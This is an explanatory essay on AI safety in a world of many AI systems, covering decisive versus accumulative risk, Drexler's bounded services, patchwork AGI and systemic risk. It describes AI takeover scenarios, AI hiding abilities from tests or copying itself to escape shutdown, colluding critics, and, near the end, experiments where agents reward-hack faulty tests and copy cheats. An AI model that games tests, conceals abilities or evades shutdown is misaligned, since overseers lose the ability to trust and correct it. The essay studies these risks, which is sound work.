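# AI safety strategies for a gradual transformation through many systems

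## Two ways powerful AI could change the world

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, up to and including human extinction. Much of the field developed around one scenario, the single decisive system, in which one AI system or one developer's systems become so capable that their behaviour alone determines the outcome for everyone. In the other scenario, a diffuse transformation, many firms, governments and individuals use many AI systems for their own reasons, and society changes without any single step deciding the result. A safeguard that works by examining one dangerous system may not work when the danger comes from how thousands of ordinary systems interact.

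The best-known story of a single decisive system is the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made popular. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes its steps. Engineers give a superintelligent AI the harmless-looking goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The AI first acquires computing power, which makes it better at acquiring everything else. Its control spreads through economic networks to factories and energy grids, and each gain makes it harder for outsiders to intervene. It gets rid of humans, without malice, because they might switch it off and their bodies contain useful material.

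A diffuse transformation looks more like ordinary business. *Gradual disempowerment*, an introduction from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes a scenario in which a financial firm deploys AI trading systems that beat human traders, politicians win elections with the help of AI advisers, and their competitors copy them. Later, a company's board tries to overrule its AI's advice, and the share price falls because the AI had the better strategy. Officials discover that they do not understand the systems behind key public services well enough to change them. All of this happens without anyone seizing power. The systems are still pursuing the measures of success that people gave them, but those measures do not quite match what is good for people.

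Both stories share some terms. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and acting on its surroundings. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people want. The paperclip maximiser is misaligned because it follows its instructions exactly but doesn't do what people want.

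Stories like the paperclip one usually depend on an AI gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines this as a position of superiority that would let an agent achieve complete world domination. A technology sufficient to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be sufficient now. An AI could cause a catastrophe without this advantage, for example by wrecking civilisation in an attack that destroyed the AI as well.

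### Speed, number and intent

Arguments about the two scenarios often conflate how fast AI capability grows, how many actors hold it, and whether any AI system seeks power. The single-system scenario usually has one laboratory's AI arriving suddenly and trying to take control. The many-systems scenario usually has capability growing slowly across many actors, with AI systems that remain obedient tools, but these features can also combine in other ways.

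Capability could jump suddenly even in a world of many actors. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes how a network of specialised agents might together reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to perform any task that humans routinely perform, even though no single agent had it. The paper calls this patchwork AGI. The network might get there slowly, as skills accumulate, or almost overnight, if someone introduced a better orchestrator, a program that divides up tasks and sends each part to the agent best equipped for it.

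The intent of the AI systems is also a separate matter. If one laboratory had an enormous lead and a perfectly obedient AI, the danger would come from whoever gave the orders. A world of many developers could contain several AI systems that seek power. As 80,000 Hours stresses, people could lose control of their future even if every effort to prevent power-seeking AI succeeded. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats such features as independent dimensions. It describes gradual loss of control as unintentional, multi-agent and non-linear, and does not specify how competent the AI systems are, so high capability is not a defining feature of the risk in this description.

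"Non-linear" is a useful reminder that "gradual" describes how many steps a change takes, not how long they last. Kasirzadeh's story of slow accumulation runs from the late 2020s to 2040, but the change could happen faster. Tomašev and colleagues note that electricity and information technology at first depressed measured productivity, because firms had to reorganise before they gained anything, and AI agents may meet the same friction. But if common technical standards made agents almost free to plug in, adoption could spike. AI capabilities can also improve quickly. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, report that the best models took six months to go from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. This is only one game, and firms change more slowly than software. Still,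 a transformation made of thousands of separate decisions could plausibly take only a few years, about as long as a major regulation can take to pass and come into force.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's prospects. On the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe comes through an abrupt, large-scale event. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's ability to recover, until an event it could once have survived causes it to collapse. She compares the process to greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually minor but add up.

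The two hypotheses differ in how a catastrophe starts, spreads and ends. In a decisive catastrophe, a single misaligned superintelligence reaches every important part of society, and its power grows unchecked. In an accumulative catastrophe, many AI systems each disrupt only the institutions near them, and these disruptions then amplify one another.

She calls her illustration the "perfect storm MISTER", after manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. In it, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs by 2040, fabricated media have made public argument almost impossible, and household devices give criminals a way into networks. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Markets that were already unstable crash, riots follow, and distrust hinders every attempt to restore order.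 Governments busy with their own emergencies cannot coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars. The ending is as violent as anything in the decisive stories, although the conditions for it developed gradually.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to how COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The example shows that a shock can spread, but the world recovered from the pandemic, so it doesn't show that the damage could be irreversible, which is harder to establish. She also considers the objection that nobody could track so many small effects. She proposes monitoring for critical thresholds and early warning signs but leaves setting those thresholds to later work, so her proposal is closer to a research programme than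 a working warning system.

The distinction still matters for governance, and Kasirzadeh recommends using two approaches together. For decisive risks, she recommends centralised control modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risks, she wants a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for trouble building up across banks.

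### Where the diffuse picture came from

Bostrom's early paper *Existential Risks* (2002) describes both pictures. It sorts possible disasters into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. Bangs are sudden extinctions, such as one caused by a badly programmed superintelligence that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns the matter of the solar system into a calculating device. Crunches permanently halt humanity's development, and shrieks lock in a very narrow version of a good future. In a whimper, an advanced civilisation evolves gradually and irrevocably away from everything people value. Bostrom expected this to take a relatively long time. He also thought it might be impossible to halt once it had begun, so the only workable remedy could be to prevent it from starting.

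Later writers tied the slow version to AI and set it closer to the present. In 2019 Eric Drexler described advanced AI as a collection of bounded services instead of a single agent, and Paul Christiano and later Andrew Critch wrote stories of failure through competition that no participant controls. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) gave the idea its now usual name, gradual disempowerment, in *Position*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They argue that even incremental improvements in AI can erode human influence over the economy, culture and the state, as AI replaces the human labour and thought on which those systems depend. The societies they describe could keep running efficiently while no longer serving people, unlike Kasirzadeh's, which break down. By October 2026 the argument had reached a general audience through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've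 never heard of*.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects on sociological grounds that people notice what is happening to them. It criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, through feedback loops that only make matters worse. Jedlička expects political movements, conflict and changes of public mood to redirect AI's spread, so that the path may branch, reverse or jump. The criticism is a little too strong against Kasirzadeh, who allows for local recoveries. But it has some force, because in her account citizens who resist surveillance end up with more of it. Resistance could have other results, and a forecast of steady decline needs a reason to think that it won't. Jedlička shows that the outcome is open, but it could still be bad, because a backlash can come late or be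 directed at the wrong target.

### Four assumptions behind familiar safeguards

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind observe that researchers developed most current safety methods with one powerful AI in mind, including training models on human feedback and monitoring their written reasoning. These methods suit the single decisive system because an institution that builds the first AGI as one agent can measure its abilities, check its alignment and add protections. This approach assumes that there is an identifiable system to test, that a developer answers for it, that there is a moment before which people can act, and that the danger ends when the system is stopped.

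Testing AI agents separately can miss what they can do as a group. Tomašev and colleagues imagine a request for a financial report. An orchestrating agent asks one agent to find company filings, another to extract the figures and a third to run the analysis, and then writes the summary. None of the four can do financial analysis alone, so an evaluator who tested each one separately would not discover that the group can.

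The same arrangement makes it harder to assign responsibility. If an interaction between agents from different companies causes harm, each developer can truthfully say that its own product worked as intended. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "problem of many hands".

Timing is harder still, since patchwork AGI may have no clear moment of arrival. A laboratory can promise to run certain tests before it releases a model, but nobody can promise that for a network that becomes more capable as strangers add to it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest tracking how the abilities of groups of agents change over time, as well as looking for a threshold.

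In the story from 80,000 Hours, the board could switch off its AI at any time. Doing so would put the company at a disadvantage in the market, and its competitors would keep using AI, so the wider transformation would continue.

None of the four is guaranteed even in a world with a single decisive system. A sufficiently capable AI might conceal its abilities during tests, or copy itself to other machines before anyone decided to shut it down. A diffuse world doesn't remove all four either, since most agents still have an identifiable maker who can test them and withdraw them from sale. Tomašev and colleagues want protections for each agent as well as for the network. Anyone proposing a strategy for diffuse transformation has to show that it still does some good where one or more of the four is missing.

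### Which picture late 2026 resembles

The most capable models come from a few firms rather than one. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both at 169 on Epoch AI's general index of model capability, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166. Epoch AI equates a gap of 8 points with the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. All three firms are American. Epoch AI finds that US developers have built every frontier model since 2023, with Chinese models an average of seven months behind.

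Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, are close behind the best closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December 2026 the best of them, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, had a lag of 177 days. The lag is longer in cybersecurity, where Mantell and Stewart put it at six to seven months. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), which adds that users can remove these models' guardrails. A dangerous ability that only a few laboratories control may therefore become available to anyone within months.

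Ownership of AI hardware is less evenly spread. According to Epoch AI, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But companies that own chips don't necessarily use them to build frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's supply, although their share may grow.

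Use is the most widely spread part. More than a billion people use AI, and agents increasingly work in teams, but these users largely depend on a handful of models. For many of these systems, it is therefore still possible to question the developer and test the model, even where nobody oversees how the deployments affect one another. AI also hasn't replaced people wholesale yet. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch gave six leading models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, none could reliably meet Epoch's standards, and all did worse where the task called for broad judgment.

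The figures on open-weight models probably understate the leaders' advantage, since they compare only models that the public can use, and the leading laboratories have stronger ones. AI also does a growing share of these laboratories' research. If that speeds up progress, a lag of 93 days will cover a larger difference in ability than it does today, and one laboratory might pull away from everyone, as in the older picture. If rivals and open-weight developers automate their research just as fast, they will keep up with the leaders, and the diffuse picture fits better. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, sees no need to choose between the two. He thinks faster disasters may come first, but any world that gets past them will still face gradual disempowerment.

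## General capability as a collection of bounded services

Early writing on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at intellectual work, mostly pictured a single agent with its own goals. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes an alternative called Comprehensive AI Services, and much of it responds to Bostrom's arguments about powerful agents. In Drexler's model, a society could reach superhuman ability at every kind of task using AI systems that each do only a limited job.

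### Services that develop other services

In this model, a service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Typical services deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". For example, a translation system takes a document, translates it using a limited amount of computation, returns the text and then stops.

A fixed list of such systems would never be general, because someone would eventually want something that wasn't on it. Drexler therefore includes the service of developing new services. Suppose a city wants software that finds cracks in its bridges from drone footage, and no such software exists. One AI system would ask the city's engineers which cracks matter. Others would propose designs, train a model, test it and look for ways to make it fail. After release, another would gather complaints and prepare the next version.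 Each of these jobs has an end, but together the systems can meet an open-ended range of requests. Drexler intends "comprehensive" to cover everything that "general" covers in AGI, so he disagrees with the older picture about how the ability is organised, not how much of it there will be.

### Why capability does not require open-ended goals

The standard argument that a capable AI would be dangerous starts from the observation that power is useful for almost any goal. Around 1990, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarked that a machine built only to play the best possible chess could pursue that goal by turning every resource it could reach into chess-playing machinery. Bostrom generalised the point, arguing that an agent with any of a wide range of final goals does better if it survives, keeps its goals intact, becomes more intelligent, develops better technology and acquires resources. Theorists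 call this instrumental convergence.

Drexler accepts the argument but notes that it covers only goals that reach into the indefinite future. A system whose whole task is to translate one sentence gains nothing from owning more computers next year, and any effort spent acquiring them would make it a worse translator. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis also holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal. People usually cite it to show that a highly intelligent machine could have a terrible goal, but it equally implies that the goal could be small. Broad knowledge doesn't change the task either. A first-rate translator needs to understand a good deal of chemistry, history and human psychology, but its job is still to turn one text into another.

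Drexler disputes a mathematical argument that any sufficiently capable system is pursuing some overall plan for the world. The argument rests on the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which shows that an agent whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if it were maximising expected utility, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Drexler replies that these conditions are easy to meet. A system that acts only once cannot contradict itself, so it meets them trivially, and its "utility" might depend only on the quality of one translation. Collections of systems are even less like a single planner. There is no standard way to add up the utilities of different agents, and game theory has many cases in which rational agents reach a result that all of them would have wanted to change.

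These arguments show that highly capable systems *can* have limited goals, but not that developers will build them that way, which depends on what customers want. Drexler also sees the drives that Bostrom described reappearing at a larger scale. Useful software stays in use, competition improves technology, and firms that sell good services acquire resources, although no single AI plans any of this. He expects human organisations to pursue the same instrumental goals "hotly" with the help of AI services. This is probably the most important passage in his report for a diffuse transformation, because it means that companies and states would keep their open-ended ambitions and use bounded services to pursue them more effectively.

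### Faster research without a self-improving agent

In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Later writers usually imagined one AI rewriting itself. Drexler thinks an intelligence explosion is plausible but doesn't require an AI to rewrite itself. AI research consists of many human tasks, such as designing training methods, choosing model architectures, building tests and designing chips. If AI can eventually automate human tasks in general, it can automate these, and each improvement then speeds up the work that produces the next one. When Drexler wrote, automated searches were already finding better neural network designs, though people still had to define what the searches covered.

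In this process, the system that does the improving can be separate from the system it improves. His example is self-driving cars. A thousand cars can gather driving experience a thousand times as fast as one car. A central team trains a new version on all of that experience, tests it and sends it to every car. No car modifies itself, and the released software can stay fixed until the next update.

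He uses the same separation to argue that fast research need not escape human control. People who take part in every step of a research loop will slow it down, but people can set its objectives or monitor its outputs and resources from outside without having to delay it. This assumes that the products of basic research have no effect on the world until someone decides how to use them, and that the monitors can understand what they see. If automated research produces results faster than people can assess them, someone has to slow the research or approve results that no one has assessed.

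The model allows for fast and uneven progress, though it is often read as a forecast of slow and evenly spread progress. Drexler warns that conventional harms from AI may arrive sooner than people expect. He also warns that a leader whose own tools keep speeding up its research could pull far ahead of its rivals.

### The safety measures and what each assumes

The simplest measure is to discourage unneeded abilities. A developer can score a system on the quality of its results, then subtract penalties for the resources it uses and for side effects that people would care about. Stronger optimisation then makes the system narrower, much as a car built for racing cannot carry a busload of passengers. Drexler writes that well-optimised components "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination". For this to work, the objective has to be bounded in practice, the penalties have to be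 large enough to matter, and removing an unrelated ability has to save money. The last condition was more plausible in 2019 than it is now, as the section on foundation models below explains.

Developers can also limit the information a system learns and retains. They can restrict its training data, compress the system into a smaller model that retains less, or restart it from a saved copy so that nothing carries over from one job to the next. A system cannot pass on information it never had, even if nobody can interpret its internal workings. This works only if developers control everything that reaches the system, both in training and in use. They do not have that control over an agent with a web browser, a long-term memory and access to a company's files.

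Another group of measures separates roles, so that the system giving advice does not make the decision. How the adviser is scored matters a great deal. Let *p* be the probability that a client follows a piece of advice and *V* the value of the result if the client does. An adviser trained to maximise *p* × *V* can raise its score by hiding risks or flattering the client, since both raise *p*. An adviser trained to maximise *V* alone, assuming the client accepts, gains nothing from persuasion. Drexler recommends the second rule and suggests that advisers offer several options with their drawbacks and risks. He also notes that the market could undo this, because if developers succeed by attracting users, they have a reason to build advisers that people like to follow, which again rewards raising *p*.

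He is more optimistic about the largest decisions. The need for speed will push armies and trading firms to let AI make tactical choices, such as whether to intercept a missile. But strategic decisions leave time to think, and an AI able to make an excellent decision could instead offer a person excellent options. This holds only if people can tell good options from bad ones and lose little by taking the time to do so. In the 80,000 Hours scenario, the company loses market value when its board overrules its AI, but he expects this kind of pressure to be weak.

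The most ambitious measure uses AI systems to check one another. Several systems propose answers, several others criticise them, and a single honest critic is enough to expose a deception. Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that interact repeatedly and can see what the others do. Drexler would therefore use many systems with different training, different information and no memory of earlier rounds. If each of ten critics has a one-in-two chance of noticing a false answer, the chance that all of them miss it is about one in a thousand when their errors are independent, but still one in two when they all have the same blind spot.

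The scheme therefore depends on independence between systems, which is scarce in 2026 because most agents run on a handful of models. Tomašev and colleagues list as an advantage of AI collectives that their members may be copies of one base model, since copies are less likely to pursue conflicting goals. But this similarity also makes them worse at catching each other's mistakes.

Drexler does not claim that these measures make a world of services safe. Criminals could buy services too, and firms could sell products that harm the people who enjoy them. He imagines a system with access to the internet and the single objective of moving money into certain accounts. It might bet against a company's shares and then crash a power grid to make the bet pay. For such cases, he relies on defenders using advanced services to simulate attacks and build far superior security systems before dangerous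 agents exist. He leaves aside the political question of who would build these defences and whom the rest of the world would trust to run them.

### Would integrated agents win anyway?

One objection is that buyers will prefer a single agent to a collection of services. Every handover between systems loses some context, and a customer who wants a whole job done would rather not coordinate the parts. Drexler answers that complex work divides naturally into parts. Running a chemical company takes organic chemistry, finance, mechanical engineering and customer relations, which share little knowledge, and the people who coordinate them need to know only a fraction of each. A single opaque system built to do everything would reproduce these divisions internally, where nobody could inspect them. A well-designed collection could also include a service that coordinates the others, so that the customer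 can use them as if they were one system.

The comparison with companies is weaker than it looks, because people specialise partly for lack of time to learn several professions, while a developer can train one model in all of them and copy it at almost no cost. Specialised systems may still be cheaper to run or easier to test. But buyers notice price and convenience long before they notice how well an outsider could inspect a system, so the safety benefits of separation won't necessarily persuade them to choose specialised systems.

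Drexler can also reply that an agent that carries out a customer's task is a service. His model allows for this, since it includes agents among its products, and he rejects only the need for self-modifying agents with open-ended goals. Counting such agents as services makes the model more accurate but less reassuring, because an agent that works for days on a vaguely worded assignment, acquiring files and permissions as it goes, has several of the features that made the single agent worrying.

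A related objection is that anyone could assemble services into a dangerous agent. Drexler concedes this, writing that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and he expects someone to build a dangerous agent unless others actively prevent it. But he disputes the setting of Bostrom's takeover stories, in which an agent is far more capable than the rest of civilisation combined. An agent that emerged in a world full of advanced services would face defenders with similar abilities, and developers would already have seen smaller failures.

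That defence needs powerful services to exist for some time before powerful agents do. Language models have shortened that period. The same model that translates a letter can pursue a goal over many steps once a developer gives it tools and a program that keeps feeding its results back to it. It can also play a scheming agent if someone asks it to. Good services and capable agents have therefore arrived almost together, which leaves defenders little of the head start Drexler wanted them to have.

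### What foundation models changed

OpenAI released GPT-2, an early general-purpose language model, the month after Drexler's report appeared. Such models became known as foundation models, because developers train them once on broad data and then adapt them to particular uses with relatively little extra work. The report suggests a different picture, in which developers build a separate system for each task and automation spreads through the economy one task at a time.

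Change that comes through many separate deployments could still be quick if they all adapt the same general model. Suppose a hundred tasks each cost $10 million to automate separately. The total is $1 billion, and firms would start with the most profitable task and work down the list. Now suppose a general model costs $500 million and adapting it to each task costs another $5 million. The total is the same, but no task is automated until the first $500 million has been spent, and then every task becomes cheap to automate at about the same time. Real models improve in steps, so the jump would be less abrupt than in this example.

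Foundation models also concentrate supply, because only a few firms can afford to train the best ones. Thousands of apparently different services may be built on the same model, and a flaw in that model can spread to all of them. However, regulators have fewer developers to oversee, and fixing the model can correct many products at once. It isn't clear which effect is larger, but neither would arise if each service were developed separately.

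Drexler's model describes what systems do and deliberately leaves open how they work inside. One general model that translates, summarises and writes code therefore counts as three services, and its breadth makes it easier to adapt to each. However, the safety argument that relied on narrowness does not hold for such a model. Drexler wrote that competences far from a system's task would be "reliably absent", so that a translation system could not, for example, guide a vehicle. A translation product that runs on a foundation model may have many unrelated abilities, which a clever user can bring out. Only its instructions and permissions limit it to translation, and these are easier to change than it is to add an ability that a system lacks.

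### Which predictions fit 2026

Drexler's account of how AI research would be automated has held up best. AI now does a growing share of the work at leading laboratories, through many agents and tools, without any one system having to rewrite itself. He expected human researchers to move from implementation towards describing tasks and judging results, and they increasingly do. Companies still train models centrally and release them in numbered versions, as he described. He also proposed that AI systems could learn what people approve of from the vast written record of human opinions, and language models can predict human approval well enough that developers use their predictions in training.

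His expectations about specialisation were less accurate. He wrote that for AI systems generality was "a challenge, not a default", and doubted that a single system could usefully generalise across the whole range of human knowledge. By late 2026, developers start with general models and specialise them afterwards. He did point to a translation system whose small internal networks, called experts, had spontaneously become specialised. That specialisation is real, but it involved odd fragments of grammar and meaning, and nobody can test or replace the experts like separate products.

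Drexler's claim that AGI agents "offer no compelling value" is the hardest to judge. He meant opaque systems that modify themselves and pursue their own goals in the world, and customers have not asked for those. If the claim is read more broadly, to cover agents that take on a wide range of long assignments, it was wrong, since laboratories compete to sell them. The agents of 2026 have general abilities but mostly work on bounded assignments, a combination that neither Drexler nor his opponents made central to their accounts.

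### Patchwork AGI

Drexler mainly described how people could organise advanced AI, while Tomašev and colleagues ask what might happen if nobody did. The result could be patchwork AGI, a network that is general although none of its members is general alone. They present it as a "state of affairs" in an economy of agents, and cite Drexler's model as a precedent.

In the financial report example, Agent A divides up the work and writes the summary. Agent B uses a search tool to find the filings, Agent C, which is good at reading documents, extracts usable figures from them, and Agent D runs code to analyze the figures. The report can't be completed if B, C or D is missing.

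Agent A, the orchestrator, extends what the network can do by breaking up a task that no member could do alone and reassembling the parts. If it only sent each request to the member best at it, the network would be limited to tasks its members could already perform. A better orchestrator could therefore improve the whole network suddenly, because it could make new tasks possible.

The example is modest evidence for a general capability, though. Financial analysis is one skill, and in 2026 one capable agent with a search tool, a document reader and permission to run code could write the report alone. The four agents differ largely in their access to tools. Tomašev and colleagues also mention a deeper difference, in the software around a model that guides its steps. Developers tune this software to one field, which can make the agent worse at others. Common protocols for connecting agents then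 let one agent find and use what another does well.

### The economic case for specialists

The economic argument is that most tasks don't need a frontier model. Suppose a company has a million emails to sort. A frontier model costs one cent per email and gets 99% right, while a small specialist costs a twentieth of a cent and gets 98% right. The specialist saves $9,500 and makes 10,000 more mistakes, so it is the better choice if each mistake costs the company less than 95 cents. Many routine jobs are like this, and a market would fill with cheap agents for them. Harder jobs would go to more expensive agents, and developers would focus on the programs that choose among them.

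Tomašev and colleagues add that specialists would remain in use even if frontier models became much cheaper, since specialists might still cost slightly less. This part of the argument is weak because a company also has to find a specialist, test it, connect it and replace it when it falls behind, and a slight saving may not cover that expense. Specialists are most likely to last where the same task recurs very often, or where an agent has data or tools that others cannot get.

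Agents can also divide labour more easily than human teams, because they can exchange large amounts of information quickly and one coordinator can in principle deal with every agent directly, without layers of management.

Gaps in individual agents' abilities also support the hypothesis. Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models could not complete software tasks that would take a person three hours, but models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Their abilities remain uneven, and none of the six models Mantell and Stewart tested could reliably do Epoch's own work. But the faster single agents fill their gaps, the less time a network has to become general first. If one agent becomes general on its own, the network around it is by definition no longer patchwork AGI, though it may need just as much oversight.

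### Recognising a capability with no arrival date

Tomašev and colleagues would look for networks that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking to count as general. They suggest tracking how difficult a task the best groups of agents can complete, how often new collaborations produce new kinds of abilities, and which agents exchange work with each other. A loose market in which partners keep changing might settle into a stable cluster whose members exchange work often, and this cluster could be the core of a lasting collective intelligence.

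Each of these signs is hard to measure. To establish that no member can do a task alone, an evaluator must test each member separately, with the tools it would have in use. Testing every combination is infeasible, since even 20 agents can form more than a million groups. Evaluators would have to concentrate on the groups that actually form, and to find them they would need records of traffic between agents that belong to different companies. A stable cluster might also be doing only routine work, such as payroll, so evaluators can use the map of traffic to choose which groups to test, but they still have to run the tests to learn what a group can do.

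### How it differs from Drexler's services

In both accounts, many systems together provide general capability. Drexler's collection is general because it can develop a new service whenever someone needs one, whereas a patchwork is general because it can combine existing skills, including skills that one agent buys from another. Some members of a patchwork may be agents with long assignments and wide permissions rather than bounded services.

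The larger difference is who is responsible for the design. Drexler's safety measures all need a developer who decides what each component knows, which systems check which others, and when a job ends. Tomašev and colleagues observe that people who set out to build AGI from modules could include such safeguards, but they worry more about networks that become general without anyone planning it. They therefore propose rules for the market in which agents interact. Bounded tasks and independent critics would still be useful inside a patchwork, but nobody could ensure that the whole network had them.

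### A network that hires people

A network of agents might also fill gaps in its abilities by paying people. This complicates the definition of patchwork AGI, because almost any group becomes generally capable once it includes a few competent humans. An ordinary company with some AI tools would count, which would make the term useless. Tomašev and colleagues therefore consider how much the people do and how much they decide. A network still qualifies, in a weaker sense, if it hires people only for narrow expert tasks or physical work and the agents alone set the objectives and coordinate the effort.

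A network of agents developing a new battery might pay a chemist to judge whether one measurement looks right, a workshop to build a part and a courier to deliver it. The network still qualifies, because it chose the design, planned the experiments and will decide what to do with the results. It would not qualify if the chemist reviewed the results each week and chose the next line of research, even if the agents did the same amount of work.

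The rule gives sensible answers in these cases, but it is less clear about where objectives come from. Somebody presumably asked for a better battery. If that request counts as setting the objective, hardly any network that serves customers will qualify, so the rule must apply to the many smaller goals between the request and the result. It also fits poorly with the economy that Tomašev and colleagues describe elsewhere, in which the main human role is "orchestration and verification". People who actually orchestrated the work would be doing what the weaker definition reserves for agents. A network could therefore start to qualify with no change in its software, if its managers stopped reading the plans they approved.

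Hired people also make such a network harder to contain. An operator can block an agent's access to laboratory equipment, but a person who accepts a paid job can use the equipment on the agent's behalf. That person may have no way of knowing what the job is for, because the courier sees only an address and the chemist only one measurement, just as Agent C sees only a stack of company filings.

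## Why safe AI systems can form an unsafe whole

The battery network could cause harm even if every agent and hired worker in it did a good job. Financial regulators have long dealt with similar dangers, which they call systemic risk. *Systemic Risk*, a glossary entry from the International Association of Deposit Insurers, defines it as the risk that damage to all or part of the financial system will disrupt financial services and seriously harm the real economy. A single bank's failure after bad lending becomes a systemic crisis if other banks have lent it money they can't afford to lose, and businesses that never dealt with it can no longer borrow.

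Similar institutions can also fail together without being linked. *Systemic Risk and the Financial System* describes a "domino" model, in which one institution's failure causes others to fail, and a "tsunami" model, in which a single shock hits all institutions at once and those with the same weakness fail. Among AI systems, these correspond to contagion and correlated failure. AI systems can also serve their users at the expense of third parties, and responsibility can be divided among so many members of a group that none of them checks the result.

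*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) classifies failures by what the agents are trying to do. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may end up in conflict, and agents that ought to compete may collude. It argues that aligning each agent is not enough, because even capable agents with very similar goals can produce disastrous results together. When the paper was written, most of the support came from theory, simple simulations and older kinds of software, but experiments with frontier models now provide more direct evidence.

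### Contagion in a stock market

On 6 May 2010 the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a commissioner of the US futures regulator, says that traders were already nervous about economic news from Europe and that buyers were scarce. An investment firm then started using a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth over $4 billion, on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale went.

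This rule makes sense on an ordinary day, when high volume usually means that there are plenty of buyers. But many of the contracts went to high-frequency traders, firms whose programs hold a position only briefly, and these programs began selling them to one another. According to the official report quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, they traded over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, about half of the total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Passing the same contracts back and forth raised the volume as a busy market would, so the selling program sold faster.

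Other traders spread the fall from futures to shares. A futures contract on the index normally costs about as much as the shares in it. When the futures became cheaper, traders bought them and sold the shares to profit from the difference, so a fall of about 3% in futures led to a similar fall in shares. Prices recovered much of their loss the same afternoon, after an automatic circuit breaker briefly halted futures trading.

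Chilton concluded that there was "no one culprit". The high-frequency programs traded as they had on the previous three days. Hammond and colleagues report that later research found the programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it. Someone testing any one of these programs alone in a normal market would have had little reason to reject it.

Networks of language models can pass on errors and malicious instructions. In a small experiment, Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. At first the model could correctly answer about 96% of factual questions about the articles, but by the eighth rewrite this had fallen below 60%. They also describe a study in which one malicious image spread instructions through a network of up to a million agents, and the number of steps this took grew only logarithmically with the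 number of agents. For example, if every infected agent infected one more at each step, 20 steps would be enough to reach a million.

### Contagious cheating

Behaviour can also spread between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six frontier models. At least 80% of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave each agent a programming problem with one test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. Vaid told the agents not to write code just to pass the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task, so an agent that made the faulty test pass had cheated.

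Of the Luna agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could open a shared file of their teammates' earlier code submissions, each of which an automatic check had accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Teammates did not cause all of the cheating in teams. A third of the agents cheated in the first round, when the shared file was empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which explained that the system would accept code if it passed the visible tests. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, while without it, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty file did. Agents apparently took the sentence as permission to pass the tests without following the rule.

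Catching cheats only partly prevented other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw this code cheated too. Agents can still learn from rejected code how to pass the test. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Whether a warning came before or after acceptance made an even bigger difference. After an honest teammate had pointed out the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

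Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. The code was unlabelled, and one planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

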